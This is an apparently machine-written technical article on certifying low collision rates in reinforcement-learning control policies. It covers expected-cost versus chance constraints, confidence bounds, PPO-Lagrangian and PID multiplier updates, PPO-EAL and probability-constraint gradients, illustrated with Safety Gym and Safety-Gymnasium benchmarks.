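# Certifying low collision rates in learned control policies: chance constraints, PPO-Lagrangian and conservative testing

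## What it means to certify a low collision rate

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The result is a *policy*, a learned rule that turns what a system observes into its next action. Such policies steer drones around obstacles, drive simulated cars and make humanoid robots walk, and in each case a collision is possible.

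Certifying a low collision rate means stating a limit on how often the policy may collide and then showing, by proof, testing or a mixture of the two, that the policy stays under it. The limit can apply to an average or to a probability, and it can cover one action, a whole run or some stretch in between. Two teams that both set a limit of 10⁻⁵ can therefore mean collision rates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

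### A robot among hazards

PointGoal1, a small simulated task, illustrates the differences. It belongs to Safety Gym, a suite of environments for research on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's release note, *Safety Gym* (2019), presented the suite as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. The robot, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei call Point in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moves on a flat plane. It has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards, each a number between −1 and 1. It must drive into a goal circle. When it arrives, the simulator moves the goal to a new random place and leaves everything else where it was, so the robot can reach many goals in one run.

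Hazards are scattered over the same floor. They are circles on the ground that the robot can drive across, and the only consequence is a penalty. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented a later benchmark that keeps the task. Its documentation page, *Goal*, lists eight hazards for this level, plus one vase that the robot may hit without penalty. The robot navigates by simulated lidar, a distance sensor that gives 16 readings for each kind of object, and motion sensors supply the rest of its observations.

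One run of the task, from a fresh start to its end, is an *episode*. Here it lasts 1,000 actions, and the simulator rearranges the layout before each one. During the episode the simulator keeps two separate scores:

- *Reward* is proportional to how much closer to the goal the robot has moved since the previous step, with a bonus on arrival.
- *Cost* is 1 on every step the robot spends inside a hazard and 0 on every other step, as the default settings in Safety Gym's source file *engine.py* lay down. The total over an episode, written C, therefore lies between 0 and 1,000. A robot that takes 12 steps to cross one hazard runs up a cost of 12.

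Ray and colleagues kept the reward and safety scores separate because a designer who adds a safety penalty to the reward has to choose its weight in advance, and no formula gives the weight that will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to cut through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 3 collisions in 10 million actions on this task, with one rule changed. The environment resets as soon as the robot enters a hazard, because entry counts as failure. A *collision* is therefore one entry into a hazard zone, and the 12-step crossing above counts once instead of 12 times. The paper's epochs of 1,000 actions continue after a reset, so one epoch can contain several shorter runs.

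### A limit on the average and a limit on the probability

The usual way to constrain such a robot is the *expected-cost constraint*:

E[C] ≤ d

E[C] is the average total cost per episode, taken over all the randomness in the layout, the physics and the policy's actions, which many policies sample from a probability distribution. The number d is the *cost limit*. Ray and colleagues set d = 25, which allows an average of 0.025 per step over 1,000 steps. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses 25 with 1,000-step episodes on the Goal tasks.

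A *chance constraint* limits a probability instead:

P(unsafe event) ≤ δ

For the robot, the unsafe event can be entering at least one hazard during the episode, and δ is the *risk limit*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list this as the joint chance constraint, because it covers all the steps of the episode at once. A budget version, P(C > d) ≤ δ, allows cost up to d and limits only the probability of exceeding it. With d = 0, it becomes the collision version.

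Policies that meet the same limit on average cost can have very different collision probabilities. For example, two policies with an average cost of exactly 25 both satisfy E[C] ≤ 25. If the first spends 25 steps inside hazards in every episode, it collides in every episode. If the second spends all 1,000 steps inside a hazard in 2.5% of episodes and avoids hazards in the rest, it collides in only one episode out of 40.

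A limit on expected cost can also favour the option more likely to end in catastrophe. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car with two routes to its destination. The first route has the lower average cost, so a limit on the average favours it, even if a cost above 10 means a catastrophe. But the first route also has a longer tail of very bad trips, and a cost above 10 is more likely there than on the second route.

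The field relies heavily on averages mostly because they are easy to optimize. Wachi and colleagues point out that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so a weighted sum of the two is another reward, and ordinary training methods apply. Penalty methods such as PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on cost during training, depend on this. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add that with known dynamics the expected-cost problem is a linear program, whereas a chance constraint depends on the whole course of the episode and generally makes the set of acceptable policies nonconvex. These are good reasons for an algorithm designer to use averages, but an operator probably doesn't want a robot that averages 25 steps per run in a danger zone.

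### What an average does imply

An average still gives some information about a probability, through Markov's inequality. For any quantity C that is never negative, and any a > 0:

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a

The proof takes one line. Every episode with C ≥ a adds at least a to the sum from which the average comes, so such episodes can make up at most a fraction E[C]/a of the total. Since cost in PointGoal1 comes in whole units, a collision means C ≥ 1, and setting a = 1 gives

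P(at least one collision) ≤ E[C]

With the customary cost limit of 25, this bound only puts the collision probability below 25, which is uninformative because a probability is never above 1. Guaranteeing a collision probability of at most 1% per episode with the same bound would require a cost limit of 0.01, which is 2,500 times stricter.

Such a limit is sufficient but usually stricter than necessary. The exact relation is

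E[C] = P(C ≥ 1) × (average cost of the episodes that have a collision)

If a colliding episode spends 12 steps inside hazards on average, a cost limit of 0.01 holds the collision probability to about 0.08%, when the operator asked only for 1%. The two constraints are equivalent when an episode can cost only 0 or 1, because E[C] is then the collision probability. This can be achieved by ending the episode at the first hazard entry or by using a cost that counts only the first entry.

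Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the one-way implication in the form required for training code. They divide the risk limit evenly over the time steps of the episode and count each unsafe step against its share. If the average total per episode stays within the risk limit, the chance constraint holds.

Their proof also shows that discounting future costs can void the guarantee. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so late collisions count for very little. For γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the formula in their appendix raises the bound on collision probability by a factor of roughly 2,300, so a risk limit of 1% no longer guarantees anything. Mestres and colleagues give a tighter budget that restores the guarantee but requires more caution, though they also found that discounting worked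 better in practice.

### Per action, per episode, or within the next 60 actions

A risk limit means little without its unit. Suppose that each action carries the same collision probability p, independently of everything before it. The chance of getting through n actions cleanly is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one collision in n actions) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to n × p as long as that product is small. With p = 10⁻⁵ and n = 1,000, the result is 0.00995, or about 1% per episode. One chance in 100,000 sounds negligible, and it means a collision in roughly every hundredth run.

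Kim and colleagues use a unit between the action and the episode. They label an action unsafe if it leads the robot into a hazard within the next 60 actions. The window makes sense for a moving robot because its mistake may come well before it enters the hazard. But when they measure how often their constraint fails, they count up to 60 preceding actions as unsafe for each hazard entry, so the share of unsafe actions is about 60 times the number of collisions per action as long as collisions are rare and far apart.

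The same figure of 10⁻⁵ gives very different promises in the three units, again assuming a constant and independent rate:

| A limit of 10⁻⁵ applies to | Collisions per action | Chance of a collision within 60 actions | Chance of a collision in a 1,000-action episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| each action | 10⁻⁵ | 0.06% | about 1% |
| each 60-action window | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001% | about 0.017% |
| each episode | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00006% | 0.001% |

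In practice, collision risk is neither constant nor independent across actions, because it rises near hazards and some layouts are harder than others. The per-action rate therefore gives only an upper bound on the per-episode rate. The probability of at least one collision cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities at each step, so an average of 10⁻⁵ per action guarantees at most 1% per 1,000-action episode, however the collisions cluster.

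Converting a per-step collision rate into a per-episode probability requires the independence assumption, which can fail badly. The two policies with an average cost of 25 both spend 2.5% of their steps in hazards. If steps were independent, each episode would almost certainly include a collision. That estimate is right for the first policy but 40 times too high for the second.

Averaging over steps can also make a requirement look stronger than it is. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the joint requirement that the whole episode be safe with a requirement on the average safety of its steps, and notes that meeting the new requirement is necessary for safety but not sufficient. A robot that is safe at each step with probability 99% meets a 99% average, but if the steps were independent, it would complete a 1,000-step episode without an unsafe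 step only about once in 23,000 attempts.

A certified collision rate has to specify a length of time, whatever unit it uses. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require that from any safe state the system stay safe over the next T steps with a given probability. They chose a finite period because no policy can meet this requirement forever under unbounded random disturbances. Likewise, in the formula above, the chance of at least one collision approaches 1 as n grows, for any p greater than zero.

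### The risk limit and the confidence level

Testing a policy introduces a second percentage, the chance of accepting a policy that exceeds the risk limit, and people often confuse it with the limit itself. Suppose the limit is 1% per episode and the robot completes 300 new episodes without a collision. A policy with a true collision probability of exactly 1% would do this with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a worse policy would do it less often. The rule "accept after 300 collision-free episodes" therefore accepts a policy that exceeds the limit at most about 5% of the time.

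The 1% here is the risk limit for the robot. The 95% is the test's *confidence level*, which is how often the procedure yields a true bound when repeated on fresh data. It is not the share of episodes in which the robot drives safely, or the probability that this particular robot is safe, which would also depend on how likely a good policy was before the test. The procedure uses the test results to compute an *upper confidence bound*, a value that lies above the true collision probability with the stated confidence. After 300 episodes without a collision, this bound is just under 1%. If the test does produce some collisions, exact binomial methods still give an upper confidence bound.

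Theorems about training contain the same two numbers. Lu and Yi prove that, given enough data and some further assumptions, their algorithm has probability at least 1 − ζ of returning a policy whose chance of exceeding its cost budget is at most δ. Here ζ accounts for chance in the samples the algorithm learned from, and δ for chance in the finished policy's runs. In their safety theorem, Mestres and colleagues write δ for the risk limit and δ with a bar over it for the error probability, which are easy to confuse.

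### Held-out data, and where a safety figure comes from

The 300 episodes in that example had to be *held-out* episodes, which are new test runs not used to train the policy or to choose it over other candidate policies. *Training data* are the episodes the learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy. A good score on them proves little, because the policy may be fitted to chance features of those episodes.

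Safety Gym can easily generate new layouts for testing. Ray and colleagues did not divide the layouts into training and test sets, but the simulator draws each layout from a continuous range, so a new episode practically never repeats an earlier one. MetaDrive's *RL Environments* describes a driving simulator with separate sets of scenarios for training and testing.

Kim and colleagues use what they call internal test data to estimate how often their safety classifier errs, but these data are not held out, because the classifier is also trained on them. The data are 10 million labeled examples, half safe and half unsafe, from which the classifier learns to predict whether an action is safe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may overfit and address this with *conservative testing*, which counts the classifier's errors with a margin so that it overestimates the risk. Whether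 the margin is large enough is a separate question.

How a safety figure was obtained also matters. The cost limit of 25 is a *training target*, a value the algorithm steers towards but can miss. Ray and colleagues tested Constrained Policy Optimization, which tries to enforce the constraint at every update. Over 18 Safety Gym environments, its average cost still exceeded the limit, by about 59% of the excess from ordinary PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm) trained without the constraint.

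A *proved bound* is stronger, as long as its assumptions hold, but it can be correct and still far above the true collision rate. Mestres and colleagues report that their experiments did not meet some of the assumptions behind their guarantees, including the required number of trial runs per update, and that the guarantees were loose compared with the safety the robots actually achieved.

An *observed count*, such as 3 collisions in 10 million actions, describes those actions without any assumptions. Using it to make a claim about future actions requires a confidence calculation and the assumption that future runs will resemble the ones counted.

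Certification therefore starts with a risk limit and its unit. The next steps are to train the policy towards that limit and filter out risky actions while it runs. The finished system is then tested on held-out episodes, and any choice among candidates has to be made without invalidating that test. It makes sense to compare the promised risk limit with the collisions counted over a fixed number of actions only after these steps.

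## Training with a limit on average cost: PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian trains a policy with a penalty on cost and adjusts the penalty's weight during training to try to meet a limit on average cost per episode. The weight rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below. The designer has to choose the limit, such as 25 per episode, but not the weight.

Ray and colleagues built PPO-Lagrangian in 2019 as a baseline for Safety Gym. It combines PPO, which dates from 2017, with Lagrange multipliers, a classical tool for optimizing under a constraint. They trained it on 18 environments, with three independent runs in each. Each run used a different *seed*, the starting point for its random numbers. On average, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6% as much as ordinary PPO did, but it earned only 24% of PPO's reward. To their surprise, Constrained Policy Optimization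 did far worse on the limit, exceeding it by 59% as much as PPO did, though it kept 78% of the reward.

The algorithm looks for a solution to

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R − λ(J_C − d)

J_R is the average total reward per episode, J_C is the average total cost (E[C] in the previous section), and λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the weight on cost. If a policy's cost is above d, raising λ can make the expression arbitrarily low, so that policy cannot be the solution. If its cost is below d, the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves only the reward term. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

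### One round of training

Training repeats the following five steps, usually hundreds of times.

1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes while the program records the reward and cost of every step. The mean total cost per episode in the batch serves as the estimate of J_C.
2. Two *critics* learn from the batch. A critic is a neural network that predicts how much more the policy will collect from here on, one for reward and one for cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, keep the two separate because λ can change quickly. A single critic for reward minus λ times cost would be out of date after every change.
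3. The program compares what followed each action with what the critics predicted. This gives two *advantages*: A_R is the extra reward the action brought, and A_C is the extra cost. It combines them into A = (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
4. PPO makes actions with a positive A more likely and actions with a negative A less likely, within bounds.
5. The multiplier moves to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is its learning rate.

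Suppose cutting a corner has A_R = 2 and A_C = 1. With λ = 0, the combined advantage is 2, and the policy learns to cut the corner more often. With λ = 1 it drops to 0.5, and with λ = 3 it is −0.25, so the policy learns to avoid the corner. The sign changes at λ = 2. With a good cost critic, a bad turn has a positive A_C even if the robot doesn't enter the hazard until 30 steps later.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the policy update steady. Without the division, a multiplier of 50 would make the cost part of the update 50 times larger. Stooke and colleagues found that this could destabilize learning.

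The bounds in step 4 come from PPO's *clipped* objective. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

where clip(r) holds r between 0.8 and 1.2 at a common setting. Once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, making it more likely still brings no further gain. The new policy thus stays close to the one that collected the data, which matters because the advantages describe the old policy.

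Implementations differ in the order of the steps. The code of OmniSafe, a public library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, updates λ before the policy, but the library's documentation page, *Lagrangian Methods*, puts the λ update last, which delays its effect on the policy by one round.

### Three multiplier updates in numbers

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, start λ at 0.001 and use η = 0.035 with a cost limit of 25. Suppose that three successive batches then have average costs of 60, 40 and 20. The first update gives

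0.001 + 0.035 × (60 − 25) = 1.226

and the others follow in the same way:

| Average cost in the batch | Excess over 25 | λ after a plain update | λ after an Adam update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 1.226 | 0.036 |
| 40 | 15 | 1.751 | 0.068 |
| 20 | −5 | 1.576 | 0.089 |

The last column uses Adam, a standard optimizer that software often applies to both λ and the neural networks. Adam keeps a running average of recent excesses and divides it by their typical size, so the size largely cancels out. A first excess of 35 and a first excess of 350 both move λ by 0.035. With these settings, λ takes about 29 updates to reach 1, compared with one under the plain rule. The running average also gives the updates momentum, so λ still rises in the third round even though the cost is already below the limit.

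The same learning rate can therefore produce very different penalties in two programs. Ji and colleagues also note that a low starting value delays the search for safe policies and that a low learning rate slows convergence.

### Why cost oscillates, and PID control

In the plain column of the table, λ is higher after the third batch, when the cost is under the limit, than after the first, when the cost was more than twice the limit. λ is a running sum of past excesses, so it keeps growing until the cost falls to the limit. The penalty is therefore heaviest just as the cost crosses the limit, and the cost keeps falling. λ then shrinks, reaching its lowest point when the cost has climbed back to the limit, and the cycle starts again.

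Stooke and colleagues point out that engineers know this as *integral control*, and that the quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They build on an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. In a simplified version with continuous time, the policy parameters x follow

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0

Here g is the excess cost, ∇g is its gradient, α is the multiplier's learning rate, and A is a matrix that depends on the curvature of the reward and cost functions. This is the equation of a damped spring. The term with g pulls the system back towards the limit, and A supplies the damping. If the damping is weak, the cost swings past the limit and back.

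Raising the multiplier's learning rate helps only up to a point. When Stooke and colleagues raised it for a simulated four-legged robot, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared, but reward fell because λ was jumping between extremes. The convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so cost can stay above the limit for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

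Their solution borrows from the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard device for holding a quantity such as a temperature at a set value:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × running sum of excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The running sum is the same as the old rule. The proportional term responds to the current excess, and the derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. For example, with K_I = 0.035, K_P = 0.05 and no derivative term, costs of 60, 40 and 20 give multipliers of about 3.0, 2.5 and 1.3. The penalty starts high and falls as the cost falls. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds damping.

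Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments when they used the plain rule. Adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training in all four environments where they compared settings, including PointGoal1, across a wide range of learning rates. Settings tuned on one task can also fail on another, because multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the required λ ten times larger. After they rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient to correct for this, training on PointGoal1 looked nearly the same with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

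Other evidence on PID control is less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the plain multiplier, even after heavy tuning. In its car navigation task, PID lowered the mean cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83. Ji and colleagues warn that each of the three gains can disrupt training if it is too large.

Tight limits cause a further problem for anyone who wants a very low collision rate. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the running sum grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. It replaces the sum with a weighted average that gradually discounts old excesses. But if the cost settles at the limit, such an average decays to zero, and the part of the penalty that was holding the cost there disappears.

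### A second penalty: PPO-EAL

In June 2026, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, proposed adding a squared penalty to the usual one. For a single constraint, they maximize

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (β/2) × max(0, J_C − d)²

The new term is zero within the limit and grows quickly beyond it. In the policy update, it raises the weight on cost from λ to λ + β × excess, so the correction starts before λ has built up. EAL stands for *exact augmented Lagrangian*. It is called "exact" because of a theorem that applies for some finite β and with λ near its best value. Under those conditions, a policy that keeps within the limit and is a stationary point of this expression also satisfies the conditions for a local optimum of the original problem. Penalty methods without a multiplier can need an extremely large or infinite β.

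A variant called PPO-EAL-m also adds k_d × (change in cost since the last round) to each multiplier update. Ding and colleagues call this momentum, but over the rounds these terms add up to k_d times the current cost, minus a constant, so the variant is very close to the proportional control of Stooke and colleagues. A comparison with PID-Lagrangian would have been useful, but Ding and colleagues did not include one.

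They tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing one pole, balancing two poles, reaching with a robot arm and walking on four legs. Each limit capped the share of steps on which a physical quantity could be too high. For example, the walking robot's joint torque could exceed 75 newton metres on at most 0.005% of steps. By their count, PPO-Lagrangian met every limit. PPO-EAL-m earned less than 2% more reward on three of the tasks, but on the arm task it scored 33.7 and PPO-Lagrangian scored 18.7. Ordinary PPO, which has no constraint, scored only 18.5 on the arm task, so the penalty probably wasn't the reason for PPO-Lagrangian's low score.

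The safety results also depended on the seed. The main walking comparison used a single seed. Ding and colleagues then trained PPO-EAL-m with five seeds, and the averages met all three limits. However, two of the five runs clearly broke at least one limit, and a third run was marginally over. Without the momentum term, three of the five runs broke at least one limit. They do not report PPO-Lagrangian's results for the extra seeds.

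The theorem offers limited support for these results because it requires β to be above an unknown threshold. In the experiments, β equalled the multiplier's learning rate. When β was 50 or 100 times larger, the robot exceeded some of its limits.

On a real robot arm that fits gears onto shafts, PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, against 30% for ordinary PPO. In successful trials, the peak contact force averaged 53 newtons with ordinary PPO, 29 with PPO-EAL and 22 with PPO-EAL plus momentum. All three averages are above the 15-newton threshold used in training. The constraint limited how often the force exceeded that threshold but did not cap the peak, so these figures are consistent with it. Ding and colleagues describe such constraints as "soft". The hardware trials did not include PPO-Lagrangian.

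### Missed limits on a racetrack

Tetteh and Fleming, also in June 2026, reported a case where most of these methods missed the limit. They used FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car drives around a track for 1,000 steps and pays a cost of 1 for every step in contact with a barrier or cone. The cost limit was 25, and each method had one million training steps and three seeds. The average costs at the end of training were:

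| Method | Track with cones | Track with barricades |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 217.0 | 269.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 67.9 | 55.8 |
| PID-Lagrangian | not run | 22.8 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| P3O | 133.0 | 58.7 |

P3O, which has the worst result among the constrained methods, penalizes excess cost directly and has no Lagrange multiplier. All the constrained methods in the table earned returns below 1, so the cars made almost no progress.

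Tetteh and Fleming blame a "structural limitation" of reactive methods. The simulator records a cost only once the car is touching something, and λ rises only after the average cost has exceeded the limit, which they consider too late at racing speed. Their method adds a warning signal from a vision-language model, which scores camera images for danger. The version that also adjusts for the model's confidence reduced the cost on the barricade track to 22.5, with a return of 31.8 and four of five seeds within the limit.

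Part of this explanation is doubtful. Costs do arrive late, but the cost critic is there to trace them back to earlier actions, and λ is a weight for the whole training run that was not meant to react within an episode. A simpler explanation for the low returns is that a million steps were probably too few to learn racing from the task reward alone. Even on an empty track, ordinary PPO earned only 1.6, while most methods with extra reward from the vision model earned over 50. For comparison, Stooke and colleagues show training curves of 40 million steps for a four-legged robot.

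A short training budget might also explain the missed limits, because λ may not have had time to grow. Tetteh and Fleming give this explanation for another task, the hardest maps in the driving simulator MetaDrive, where λ finished between 0.10 and 0.93. In the run with the highest early costs, the plain rule would have pushed λ to about 23 within five rounds, so they probably used Adam instead. The number of λ updates is unclear because the paper gives 2,000 steps per round, which would mean 500 updates in a million steps, but also refers to a budget of 50 rounds.

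Adam would also explain why changing the cost limit made almost no difference in another experiment. Tetteh and Fleming trained a version of PPO-Lagrangian with the vision model's reward on the barricade track at limits of 15, 25 and 35, with a single seed for each of the two new limits. The final costs were 42.5, 40.7 and 46.5. Adam's steps barely depend on how far the cost exceeds the limit, so λ should follow nearly the same path in each run as long as the cost is above all three limits. Tetteh and Fleming instead take the result as evidence against reactive methods.

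There is also evidence against the short-budget explanation. When Tetteh and Fleming restarted the MetaDrive runs with λ at 0.5, the worst run finished with λ at 1.57 and still had a catastrophic cost (more than four times the limit) in 55% of test episodes, exactly as before. They also retrained PPO-Lagrangian on the barricade track without the vision software, using two new seeds and the same budget of a million steps. This time the average cost was 20.9, within the limit, and the return was 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian can therefore meet the limit with this budget and the reactive design, although these cars did so by hardly driving.

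### What a fair baseline needs

PPO-Lagrangian is a common baseline for new methods, but comparisons can easily make it look worse than it is because the experimenter chooses its cost limit. A policy trained with d = 25 that spends 25 steps per episode inside hazards has met its limit. If it collides more often than a method designed for one collision in 100,000 actions, the difference mostly reflects their different targets.

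The limit should therefore match the claim. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, do this for a claim about reaching a goal by giving failure a cost of 1 and success a cost of 0. PPO-Lagrangian's limit on average cost is then also a limit on the probability of failure.

A strict limit also requires new multiplier settings. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode, each episode can have at most one collision, and a batch contains 20 episodes. A policy exactly at the limit has no collisions in about 82% of batches. A batch with one collision has an average cost of 0.05 and, with η = 0.035 and the plain rule, raises λ by only 0.0014. If someone changed only the limit, the penalty would therefore hardly change during training.

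A comparison also needs several cost limits, because each one gives a single point on the trade-off between reward and cost. Stooke and colleagues used limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 on one of their tasks. The comparison needs several seeds too. On the cone track, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost of 67.9 had a standard deviation of 49.7 across three runs, so a single run could have been within the limit or far above it.

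Both methods should have the same amount of data. When two agents both meet the limit, Ray and colleagues rank them only if they have had equal numbers of interactions with the environment. The total for each method should include data for any additional models, such as the 10 million labelled examples for Kim and colleagues' safety classifier.

Finally, a claim about the finished policy should be based on that policy's own cost. Ray and colleagues also record the average cost per step over all of training, which matters if the robot learns in the real world, where every collision does damage. But that average includes crashes by early policies that nobody will deploy, and it can hide oscillation. A run that swings between 0 and 50 can have the same average as one that stays at 25, but its final cost depends on when training stops. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that misses the limit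 below every agent that meets it, regardless of reward.

### What PPO-Lagrangian guarantees

PPO-Lagrangian is so common partly because it adds little to PPO, only a second critic, a subtraction and a one-line multiplier update. It is also *model-free*, meaning that it needs a cost signal but no equations for the robot's motion or map of the hazards. OmniSafe and FSRL, another public library, both provide it, and FSRL includes PID control and the division by 1 + λ as options. More complex methods have not clearly replaced it. It stayed much closer to the limit than Constrained Policy Optimization in the 2019 benchmark, and in 2026 it met all the limits in the four simulated tasks of Ding and colleagues.

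The convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume, among other things, that λ changes much more slowly than the policy. Under those assumptions, training approaches a policy that is at least locally optimal and has an average cost within the limit d. This guarantee covers only expected cost in the training environment after enough training, so it does not apply to intermediate policies or to a run that stops early. If every collision costs at least 1, Markov's inequality also puts the collision probability per episode at or below d, but that is informative only when d is below 1. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a different problem from training under a constraint, and estimates a finished policy's failure rate from independent test episodes.

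## Training against the probability of a collision

The simplest way to train for a low collision probability is to give each episode a cost of 1 if it contains a collision and 0 otherwise. The average of this *violation indicator* is the collision probability, so the usual limit on average cost is already a chance constraint.

### The gradient of a collision probability

The indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so a program cannot usefully differentiate it. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, differentiate the probabilities of whole episodes instead. Let ξ be the record of an episode, P_θ(ξ) its probability under a policy with parameters θ, and I(ξ) the indicator. Then

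P(collision) = Σ P_θ(ξ) × I(ξ)

and, since ∇P = P × ∇log P,

∇P(collision) = E[I(ξ) × ∇log P_θ(ξ)]

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities of the physics. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the physics terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. This leaves

∇P(collision) = E[I(ξ) × Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)]

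where π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at step t. A program can estimate this average from recorded episodes, without a model of the robot.

For example, suppose a robot takes a shortcut with probability q = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the shortcut ends in a collision one time in ten. At θ = 0 the robot takes the shortcut half the time and collides in 5% of episodes. Each episode with a collision contributes ∇log q = 1 − q = 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, so the average over all episodes is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Differentiating the true collision probability, 0.1q, also gives 0.025.

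In each round, the policy follows the reward gradient minus λ times this collision gradient. The usual rule then updates λ, with the share of episodes with a collision replacing the average cost and δ replacing the cost limit.

Chow and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a locally optimal policy. They assume finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length, a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, and at least one policy strictly inside the limit. Their result also covers the budget version of the constraint. For that version, they offer a variant with a critic and add the remaining budget to the state, because using more of the budget matters more when little is left.

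Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gradient for the opposite event, staying safe through the whole episode. Their formula is essentially that of Chow and colleagues with the sign reversed, although they describe it as the first explicit expression for such constraints. The two versions have the same average, but at one collision per 1,000 episodes the safe version is roughly 30 times noisier because it adds up 999 terms that nearly cancel. Subtracting 1 from the safe indicator removes the difference.

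### Too few collisions to learn from

Only episodes with a collision contribute to the estimate. At one collision per 1,000 episodes, the probability that a batch of 30 episodes contains no collisions is 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. In those batches the safety part of the gradient is zero, so the update optimizes the policy for reward alone while the multiplier gradually decreases. In a batch with one collision, the estimated rate is 1 in 30, more than 30 times the true value, and the update discourages every action in that episode, including harmless ones.

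Larger batches help, but the numbers grow quickly:

| Collision probability per episode | 30-episode batches with no collision | Episodes for ten expected collisions | Actions, at 1,000 per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.97% | 1 million | 1 billion |

Even with ten collisions, the estimated rate is typically off by about 32%, and training needs a new estimate after every policy update. More generally, Tangri and Calliess (2026) state in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that for N episodes with violation probability p, the variance of the estimate divided by the squared signal scales as 1/(pN), for both the constraint value and its gradient.

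Chow and colleagues avoided the problem by using a mild risk limit of 5% and 500,000 sample trajectories, on a purchasing problem of at most 20 steps. Mestres and colleagues found that the indicator tended to stall learning on their robot tasks, possibly because it is sparse, and trained on a per-step cost instead.

### The safety paradox

A critic can spread the information from one collision over many states, but it still needs collisions to learn from. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue that as the policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations, so the critic becomes less accurate and the policy becomes less safe again. They call this the *safety paradox*. Sparse rewards do not have this problem, since an agent that finds more reward also gets more examples of it.

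Their critic estimates E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps until the first violation. The value is near 1 when a violation is imminent and near 0 when it is far off. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the estimate averages K runs, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| × σ/√K + (ln γ)² × σ²/γ^μ

With γ = 0.99 and 100 runs, this bound is about 28% for a policy that violates the constraint after 100 ± 30 steps, and about 7,500% for one that violates it after 500 ± 70 steps. Yang and colleagues also prove, under further assumptions, that a safer policy has a larger σ.

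These theorems show that the bound grows, but the error itself may not. The bound must be loose, because its second term does not shrink as K grows, even though the average of K independent runs converges to the true value. The theorem about σ also covers only states from which each step has at least a 50% chance of bringing the robot nearer to a violation, a condition that a safe policy is unlikely to meet.

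The experiments are more convincing. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of their algorithm on 14 Safety-Gymnasium environments, including PointGoal1. In the plain version, violating samples fell below 1% of the stored data in nearly all environments, and cost kept spiking late in training. The other version adds a second policy, which learns to cause violations while staying close to the main one. Once more than 95% of states look safe, the second policy collects half of the new data. The program reweights the second policy's samples by how likely the main policy was to take the same actions.

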